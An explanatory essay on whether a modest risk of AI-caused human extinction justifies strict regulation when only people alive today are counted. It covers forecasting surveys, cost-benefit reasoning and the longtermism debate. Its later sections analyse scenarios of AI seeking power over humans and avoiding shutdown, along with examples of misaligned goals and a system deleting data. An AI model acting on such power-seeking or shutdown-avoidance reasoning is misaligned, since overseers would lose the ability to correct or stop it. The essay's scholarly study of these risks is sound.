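# Does a modest risk of human extinction from AI justify strong regulation, counting only people alive today?

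## What is the argument, and why leave future generations out of it?

Some AI researchers, economists and politicians think that advanced artificial intelligence could kill every human being. Much of the writing on this danger appeals to the enormous number of people who might live in the future if humanity survives. Another argument is based only on the roughly eight billion people alive today. Its conclusion is that even a modest chance of their deaths is reason enough for governments to regulate AI strictly. The reasoning is the same as for road safety or clean air, where a government compares what a measure costs its citizens with what the drop in their risk of dying is worth to them.

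In steps:

1. The probability that AI kills everyone is modest but real.
2. Those deaths would be a loss to people alive now.
3. Some regulation would lower the probability by a meaningful amount.
4. That regulation would cost people alive now less than the reduction is worth to them.

Therefore governments should adopt the regulation.

The move from step 4 to the conclusion relies on an unstated rule that a government should adopt a measure when its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing eight billion lives is therefore an expected loss of 80 million lives.

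### Extinction and its neighbors

Extinction risk is the probability that AI causes the death of all humans within a stated period. A modest risk, in this argument, is roughly 0.1% to 10% over the coming decades.

Published risk figures often cover more than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk*, uses that term for threats of extinction and also for threats that would permanently and drastically destroy the potential of intelligent life for desirable development. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, a chapter that makes the case to the US government based on people alive today, count "global catastrophes", events that kill at least five billion people. The choice of measure can change the number a great deal. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that, over the next hundred years, the risk of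 an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is about 0.1%, while the risk of a full-scale nuclear war is about 5%.

The forum post *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism* therefore distinguishes extinction from other existential catastrophes. Eight billion deaths are plainly bad for people alive now, but other existential catastrophes, such as the permanent lock-in of bad values, count as catastrophes mainly because of their effects on the long-term future. A commenter replied that an irreversible collapse of technology would be terrible for living people too. Both points seem right. An argument that counts only people alive today can include catastrophes short of extinction, but only to the extent that they would harm those people.

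### Baseline risk and risk reduction

Baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe if the government does not adopt the proposed rule. Risk reduction is how many percentage points the rule would take off that probability. People who argue about AI tend to quote the baseline, but the rule's only benefit is the reduction.

Suppose one person puts the baseline risk at 5% and thinks a licensing scheme would bring it down to 4.9%. Another puts it at 0.5% and thinks the scheme would bring it down to 0.4%. Their baselines differ tenfold, but they should value the scheme equally because both think it would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or eight million lives in expectation. Someone who puts the baseline at 50% and thinks the scheme would change nothing should value it at zero. The baseline matters because it limits how much a rule can reduce the risk, so no rule can take more than 0.1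 percentage points off a risk of 0.1%.

Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, showed mathematically that the right amount to spend on avoiding a disaster depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. The paper reviews *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, a 2004 book by the American judge Richard Posner, whose rule of thumb compared what a society spends on avoiding a disaster with the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Let E be the spending, L the loss and P(E) the probability that remains after the spending. The best policy minimizes E + P(E)·L, so spending should rise until one more dollar of precaution cuts the expected loss by one dollar. If P(E) = kE^(−a), where a measures how strongly the risk responds to spending, the best level is E = a·P(E)·L. Posner's rule is then correct only when a equals 1. When a is 0.01, society should spend a hundredth of the expected loss. Parson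 notes that if no available measure can lower the probability, the right amount to spend is zero, however terrible the catastrophe. The rule can also fail when spending is very effective, because an inexpensive measure may remove a risk entirely for far less than the expected loss.

The benefit of a rule also depends on the other measures in force. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than a thousand people, and an outbreak of that size has a 10% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and a detection network would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only a further quarter of a point.

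Step 4 involves putting a price on these reductions. Economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total amount a population will pay for small reductions in the risk of death that together save one life in expectation. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to eliminate a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, their VSL is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

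### What "strong" covers

Strong regulation means binding rules that can stop or delay an AI system. Disclosure rules and voluntary tests fall outside it.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Power to stop or delay a system |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish information about a system and its known dangers | None |
| Voluntary testing | Let outsiders test a system, if the developer agrees | None |
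| Licensing | Get a permit before training or releasing a system | Yes, by refusal of the permit |
| Risk ceiling | Show that a system's risk lies below a fixed limit | Yes, until the developer shows it |
| Enforced pause | Halt some kind of work for a period | Yes, for that period |
| Ban | Never build some kind of system | Yes, with no end date |

The four steps could all hold for licensing but not for a ban. The term "strong regulation" obscures much of the dispute, because two people can both favor it while having in mind measures whose costs differ by trillions of dollars.

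The literature behind the argument also supports milder measures than the argument does. The only AI measure whose cost Shulman and Thornley estimate is research funding for AI safety and governance, at up to $10 billion over a decade. They do not estimate the cost of any rule that would stop a system. They list paying researchers to abandon dangerous technologies among the policies that would burden the present generation too heavily, and they warn that very cautious regulation could deprive living people of new consumer goods and cures for diseases. *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum 2015) similarly argues that giving up a technology altogether may be so large a sacrifice that only benefits to the far future could sometimes justify it. Anyone who cites these works in favor of a ban on advanced AI has to show separately that the ban would be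 justified for people alive today.

### The longtermist argument

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. It starts from the simple and attractive idea that a person matters equally whenever they live. Its case against extinction counts the same eight billion deaths and adds the loss of everyone who would have lived later. Humanity could continue for millions or billions of years, as Greaves and Tarsney observe in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, so the people who might yet live vastly outnumber those alive today. Even a small chance of humanity lasting that long makes the expected number of future people enormous. If their lives would be good, and if a future with more good lives is better than one with fewer, then losing those lives is far worse than the eight billion deaths. Beckstead, Singer and Wage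 hold that the worst thing about extinction is that there would be no future generations. Greaves and MacAskill go further in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), arguing that effects on the far future should largely determine how a society spends its money and how individuals choose careers.

Counting future people greatly lowers the estimated cost of saving a year of life by reducing extinction risk. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie valued human extinction at 10^16 lost years of life. They assumed that spending $250 billion would cut the risk from biological threats by 1% of its existing level. With a baseline risk between 0.05% and 2% per century, saving one year of life would cost between 12.5 cents and $5. If we count only the eight billion people alive today and give each fifty more years, the loss shrinks to 4 × 10^11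 years. The cost per year saved then rises 25,000-fold, to between about $3,100 and $125,000. By the standards of rich countries, the lower figure is still a bargain and the upper one is debatable. The case may well survive without future generations, but it then depends on the actual probabilities, which longtermists can almost ignore.

### Two complaints against it

Shulman and Thornley accept that the longtermist argument has persuaded many people. Their complaint is that democratic governments cannot use it, for two reasons.

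The first is that many citizens reject the longtermist premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people whether extinction is uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. Only 23% judged that it is. The share rose to 50% when people were prompted to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. So the premise is unpopular when people first hear it, but opinion on it shifts easily. Baum cites a study in which people discounted lives saved a century from now at 8% a year, which makes one life today worth about 2,200 lives then. Baum adds that none of the studies directly tests what people think of the longtermist argument.

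The other complaint is that the argument justifies too much. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, almost any reduction in the risk of extinction, however small, is worth almost any sacrifice by people now alive. Shulman and Thornley describe how a government might act on this. It could build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilization and never rejoin the rest of the world, and fund such projects by raising taxes on consumption and cutting Social Security, medical care and parks. A government that tried this would lose the support of most of its citizens. A policy based on what citizens would themselves pay for safety avoids such extremes, because it seldom costs them much more than the safety is worth to them.

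Future generations can still count indirectly, because citizens may be willing to pay something for the sake of people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley would add that amount to the benefits. Five dollars a year from each American would come to $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough to build extensive refuges from catastrophe.

AI gives a further reason to set the future aside. AI systems that killed everyone might carry on afterwards, whereas an asteroid would leave nobody to do so. The forum essay *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that such systems could go on to build a flourishing civilization, in which case the long-term future would not be lost. A related essay, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, uses this point against the longtermist case for slowing down, but grants that replacing humanity would be an absolute disaster for the eight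 billion people now alive. The present-people argument does not depend on whether a civilization without humans would be valuable.

The argument also doesn't depend on a person-affecting view, which holds that outcomes are better or worse only because of how they affect particular people (in this debate, usually people alive now). The argument will appeal to people who hold that view, but a longtermist can also accept every step and just think it leaves out most of the loss.

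### Ord's reply and Thornley's answer

Shulman and Thornley posted a version of their chapter, *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who use evidence and calculation to decide how to do good. Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is one of the main longtermist works, disputed the charge of overshoot in the comments.

On many moral views, Ord wrote, it would be especially bad for one generation to end humanity for good. Someone might think so because they feel bound to the ten thousand generations before them and don't want to be the one who breaks the chain. Ord saw no reason why all such views should demand too much. Even a longtermist who thinks that people matter equally at every date need not demand vast sacrifices, just as someone who thinks that people matter equally in every country need not. A moral theory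 can limit the sacrifices it requires of a person, and especially those it lets a government force on people for the benefit of others. Ord also noted that *The Precipice* proposes raising the world's spending on these risks at least a hundredfold, from under 0.001% of world output, with perhaps 1% as a longer-term target. He thought this was not very different from the $400 billion in Shulman and Thornley's plan, which is about 2% of a year's US output.

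Thornley conceded that the complaint had been aimed at the best-known longtermist argument, which rests on the enormous expected number of future lives, and that other longtermist arguments may well not overshoot. But those arguments give a government little help in deciding how far a measure must reduce the risk, per billion dollars of cost, to deserve funding. Thornley thought Ord's spending target was a good one, and noted that the $400 billion would cover a decade, which makes it about 0.2% of output a year.

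Ord and Thornley disagreed less about budgets than about principles. Ord's reply successfully defends longtermism as a family of views. Thornley's answer still holds, though, because a limit on sacrifice sets the most a government may demand without settling what it should buy below that limit. Willingness to pay, whatever its other faults, provides a standard for that decision.

### Where the idea came from

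Posner's 2004 book applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroid strikes, accidents in particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. According to Baum, Posner argued that some precautions against extinction make sense even for people who value only the present generation and the next. But Posner did give future lives some weight when he priced extinction by asteroid at $600 trillion. He doubled the six billion deaths to allow for future lives and valued each life at a deliberately low $50,000. He mentioned superintelligent machines but did not analyze them, because he judged that they would need decades of scientific advance.

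Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, instead counted all future lives, which made even very improbable extinctions worth preventing. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective*, place that paper in a line of thought that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. Shulman and Thornley advise against counting benefits as a longtermist and then applying the spending thresholds of ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and they cite Matheny's paper as an example. Baum surveyed catastrophic risks in 2015 and found that people could reduce a large part of the total, probably most of it, for the sake of things they already care about.

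In May 2023 a group of AI scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, proposed no specific measures and did not mention future generations. In a lecture published on the Australian Treasury's website as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh told economists that standard methods support large spending to prevent extinction even if future generations are given no weight. Leigh himself found it hard to believe that future lives have no value.

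Some critics nevertheless treat all talk of extinction as longtermism. CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank, published a commentary saying that such fears echo a flawed philosophy. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, describes longtermism as giving the probability of extinction more weight than a present improvement such as a new hospital. This objection does not apply to the present-people argument, which measures both extinction risk and present improvements by their effects on people alive today.

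### Where critics leave the argument

Some critics reject the argument because they think the probability is far too low to matter, or because they think nobody can know it. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* takes the latter position and argues that forecasts are unknowable, not just uncertain, when they reach beyond a decade and stack several assumptions. Economists use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where the evidence does not support any single probability.

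Hardly anyone denies that the deaths would be a loss to the people who die. The opponents of delay quoted above explicitly accept this.

The claim that regulation would lower the risk has many more opponents. In reply to the one-sentence statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority* that people who misuse AI are a likelier and earlier danger than a rogue system, and that the rules industry leaders had proposed would further cement those leaders' power. A critic can also doubt that one country's rules would restrain developers in another. Such critics may think the baseline risk is high and still expect regulation to reduce it by almost nothing.

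Other critics accept that regulation would reduce the risk but object to its downsides. AI could benefit living people too, perhaps through medicine that lengthens their lives, and a rule that delays those benefits would harm some of them. Lazar and colleagues argue that present harms from AI are more urgent, and a legislature that works on extinction has less time for them. Parson doubts that willingness to pay is always the right measure. It works well for asteroids, where the only question is how much to spend. But when the remedy is to restrict research, the choice concerns what kind of society people want, and Parson thinks no sum of individual payments can represent that choice. Strong AI regulation looks more like restricting research than like asteroid defense.

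A last group objects to using expected value to get from the four steps to the conclusion. Some fear that multiplying small probabilities by huge losses invites Pascal's mugging, a case in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to oblige you to pay a stranger. Others think expected value is too lax a test when everyone might die. They prefer maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, or they hold that nobody may impose such a risk on people who have not agreed to it. People who hold either of these views may well favor strong regulation, even if the calculation in step 4 came out against it.

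## How likely is extinction from AI, and can the estimates guide policy?

Every published probability that AI will cause human extinction is a judgment, because there are no past cases to count. Most groups' median estimates for this century lie between 0.1% and 10%, the range required for the argument that counts only people alive today. But the groups disagree widely and answered different questions. Some critics conclude that governments should ignore the figures.

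### What forecasters and AI researchers have estimated

The best-known estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the participants as experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median superforecaster put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. These figures cover extinction alone. Ezra Karger, who worked on the tournament, explained in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that participants answered separate questions about "catastrophic risk", the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

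In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Some of them answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median probability that AI advances would cause this was 5%, both with no deadline and within 100 years. The third question asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so consistent answers would have put the third figure no higher than the first. Different people answered each question, which may explain part of the gap, but Grace and colleagues also found that wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey. Only 15% of the researchers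 they contacted took part.

The Forecasting Research Institute then had 22 people who disagreed about the danger work through their differences together, and reported the findings in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The "concerned" group, all experts, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Existential catastrophe included an unrecoverable collapse of civilization as well as extinction.

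The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a panel between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The panel estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and 5% and 10% if AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

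| Study | Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Survey of AI authors, 2023 | 1,321 researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances, no deadline | 5% |
| Survey of AI authors, 2023 | 655 researchers | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
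| Survey of AI authors, 2023 | 661 researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment from failure to control AI | 10% |
| Adversarial collaboration | Skeptical group | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Adversarial collaboration | Concerned group | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |

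A 0.38% risk of extinction is an expected loss of about 30 million of the people alive today, and a 3% risk is about 240 million. The figures in the lower rows can't be converted into expected deaths as directly, because they include outcomes that some or all living people would survive.

The form of a question can affect estimates even more than its content. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal quotes a Forecasting Research Institute experiment on college graduates. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for a "1-in-X" chance. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Titotal attributes this to anchoring, in which the first numbers people see pull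 their estimates toward those numbers. Percentages may raise estimates, and lottery-like odds may lower them. Grace and colleagues think a similar effect may apply to AI researchers, although their training in numbers might weaken it.

Other recent warnings don't include a probability. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favor slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 survey, only about 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity's future. The two surveys differ too much to measure a trend, but worry among researchers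 clearly extends beyond a few campaigners.

### How their other predictions have fared

The tournament also included shorter-term questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. On AI, however, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the advances that then happened, while experts had given 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Superforecasters, who had given the lower extinction estimates, were therefore more surprised by AI progress. These averages don't prove that either group was badly wrong, because even an excellent forecaster gives less than 100% to many events that happen.

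The pattern has continued. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

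This is a reason to raise any extinction estimate that assumed slow progress. The tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their extinction estimates when they assumed that AI with human-level or transformative abilities would arrive by 2070. The 2026 panelists have already adjusted somewhat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

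But someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about how dangerous it is. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. An extinction estimate depends on what powerful systems would do to the world, and forecasters have much less of a track record on that.

### What evaluators think of present systems

Evaluators can also examine existing AI systems. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its Claude models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment that had gone unnoticed was "very unlikely". Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, then reviewed the argument.

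Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their only source was the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it removed nothing.

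METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much more access to company data, reached a similar conclusion in November. It found that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but that those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Neither review estimates the probability of extinction by 2100, and a low risk in July 2026 is consistent with a 0.38%, 3% or 20% risk over the century. The main reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

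### Why some critics would ignore the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the most detailed case against using these estimates. They accept much of the argument that counts only people alive today. With billions of lives at stake, they write, even a 1% risk would have drastic implications, and governments would have to consider stopping AI development. But they reject the argument's premise that someone has established a risk of that size.

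Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A policymaker who acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the people the policy would burden, such as companies and researchers who would lose access to openly released models. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor want evidence for AI forecasts too, and they see only three ways to provide it.

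One way to estimate the risk of extinction from AI is to count similar past events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a reference class is harder in politics. A forecaster estimating the chance that Greece would leave the eurozone could have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency changes. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these reveals whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

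Another way to estimate the probability is to calculate it from a theory. This works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and how governments and companies respond to it. Some researchers use comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need, but they can't determine from this whether people would lose control of it.

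That leaves personal judgment, which varies enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to distinguish on a chart of the results. Narayanan and Kapoor say these groups differ by a factor of at least 100. A comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gives an even wider range for the tournament, from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Participants debated for months, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

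### Can a track record expose an exaggerated risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if a forecaster has often been right about other things, we can't tell from that record whether they exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold.

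The logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what then happened. F should score better than G, but only slightly:

1. The two differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up 1% of the total.
2. On those events, F's expected score is higher by about 0.0025. Averaged over all events, F's lead is about 0.000025.
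3. Scores vary by chance from one event to the next, with a variance of about 0.1. The standard error of an average over N events is therefore √(0.1/N).
4. This error shrinks to 0.000025, the size of F's lead, only when N reaches 160 million.

So it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to tell that F is better. If G's minimum is ε, F's lead is roughly ε²/4, and the required number of forecasts grows as 1/ε⁴. Under the Brier score, which measures squared errors, it would take about a trillion forecasts.

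These numbers apply only if F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, most of the chance variation cancels out, and roughly 100,000 events are enough. A test of only rare events needs far fewer. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% was right, the chance of this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, which is already reason to doubt the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call such exaggeration undetectable. Their conclusion still holds for AI, however, because there are no 300 unrelated dangers that resemble extinction from AI, and a forecaster could be accurate about floods and plane crashes but badly wrong about AI.

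The same problem affects automated forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers do not yet know how quickly that skill declines on unusual ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to join forecasting communities. Scoring rules may also raise the estimates, since the logarithmic score infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens. They argue that a forecaster who finds a wide range of values plausible will therefore report one near the top of that range.

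The point about scoring does not weaken the expected-value argument. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. The logarithmic score rewards reporting the average, about 5%. That is also the correct number for calculating expected lives lost, even though it looks close to the top of the range. The point about who becomes a forecaster is more serious. Todd's evidence that most forecasters underestimated AI's progress counts against it, but neither consideration is enough to determine how far to move the estimate.

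### Estimating the risk in steps

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) replies that AI extinction has more precedents than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. Forecasters can estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of three steps: people build AI that is more capable than humans, the AI is misaligned, and it then wipes out the humans it displaced. Each step has relevant history. AI already beats humans at chess and Go. One system that was supposed to sort data deleted all of it. Humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level.

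This answers the claim that history is no guide at all, but it does much less to narrow the range. If an analyst can only place each of the three probabilities between 10% and 90%, their product lies anywhere between 0.1% and 73%. Titotal points out that errors compound in such calculations and gives an example in which the answer was too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance at each of several stages. Trump won. A candidate who survives one stage is often more likely to survive the next, so Silver should have used higher probabilities for the later stages. The parts of an AI estimate may be linked in the same way.

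Tokson also relies on the survey of AI authors, and says that a majority put the probability of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or higher. That is true only for the question about failure to control AI. On the other questions, between 38% and 50% of respondents gave such an answer. Tokson's broader point doesn't depend on a majority, since it would still be remarkable if a third of a profession answered this way.

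Even imprecise numbers are useful. One person may call a risk "negligible" and mean one in a million, while another means 1%. Stating a number exposes the disagreement and lets people see how estimates change with events. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, two weeks before the invasion. Two people with very different estimates of AI risk can agree in advance that certain events, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid, would change their estimates.

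Numerical estimates can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of AI doom at 15% and considered that optimistic.

### Who has to prove what?

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected in the comments that if no one can estimate the risk, no one can be confident that it is negligible. By the same reasoning, no one can be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

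In a footnote to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that those who want to restrict freedom must justify their probabilities, including against the suspicion that the probabilities are too high. They think there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive and leave them out of the discussion. They add that if people ever used low estimates to argue for restrictions, those estimates would deserve the same scrutiny.

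A presumption in favor of freedom is reasonable and means that advocates of regulation must make their case first, but it does not show that the risk is small. Critics of regulation still have to say what evidence would be enough, or the presumption in effect treats the risk as zero. Tokson objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's demand is too strict because it would rule out much existing law, and points out that governments act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. Tokson then argues for caution using maximin, a different rule from expected value. Even without maximin, these examples count against requiring regulation to rest on beliefs that no reasonable person could reject.

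The presumption also can't support the claim that restrictions would make extinction more likely, because that claim is a forecast about the effects of a policy, with no reference class or track record. Nor can it justify leaving out the reasons why estimates may be too low. A government that compares costs and benefits needs its best estimate, and correcting only for errors in one direction makes the estimate worse.

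The critique still limits how much any single estimate can support. The median of a survey is not enough to justify a policy that makes sense if the risk is 3% but is disastrous if it is 0.1%. Governments don't have to settle the dispute to justify policies that make sense across the whole range, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

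### A challenge to one of the main reasons for worry

Forecasts also depend on arguments about what advanced AI would do. One of the best known is that AI systems will seek power over humans because power is useful for almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six premises: (1) people will be able to build powerful AI agents by 2070; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive; (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over humans; (5) this power-seeking will scale until humanity has lost all power; and (6) that loss would be an existential catastrophe.

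Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals, but it does not follow that an agent would pursue power regardless of the consequences. Money would help most people, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because people also care about others and the law. The argument works only if many kinds of AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim.

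Thorstad thinks two lines of support for this claim fail. The first starts from misalignment, because AI systems do learn unintended goals. For example, one agent trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests. But a system that valued green tea slightly too much would also be misaligned, and examples of small errors do not show that systems will develop goals for which they would sacrifice humanity. This weakens Tokson's second part as well, because the system that deleted its data is evidence of misalignment but only weak evidence that the misalignment is severe. Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model can describe the right action in a conversation and act differently elsewhere. Jurkovic and colleagues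 were not confident that even much more extensive tests would reveal misalignment.

The second line of support is a proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a certain model, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favor actions that keep more options open. Shutdown leaves an agent with no options, so most assignments favor avoiding it. Thorstad replies that what holds for most possible assignments need not hold for most agents that people would train. There may be many ways to harm an old woman crossing the street and only one way to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. A count of all possible goals ignores the fact that training selects among them.

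If Thorstad is right, people who based high estimates mainly on this argument should lower their estimates. But Thorstad argues only that the leading arguments have not established that AI agents will seek power, so they still might. The 5% medians in the survey also cover other routes to disaster, because they concern any AI advance that causes extinction or severe disempowerment, which could include deliberate misuse by people. The skeptical forecasters were already wary of long theoretical arguments, so their figures would hardly change.

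### Reporting ignorance separately

A single probability can hide how much its author knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) therefore proposes asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die when you have seen only three of its sides. One has a star, and two are blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. If the unseen sides resemble the seen ones, the probability is 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility comes entirely from the three sides you haven't seen.

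For AI, an expert would divide a total of 1 between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I, or everything except the evidence against. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out. Two experts can then give the same probability for very different reasons:

| C, N, I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
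|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

The expert in the first row claims to know everything relevant and thinks catastrophe is a third as likely as safety. The expert in the second row has almost no evidence either way and cannot rule out catastrophe. A policymaker who hears "25%" from both would miss this difference.
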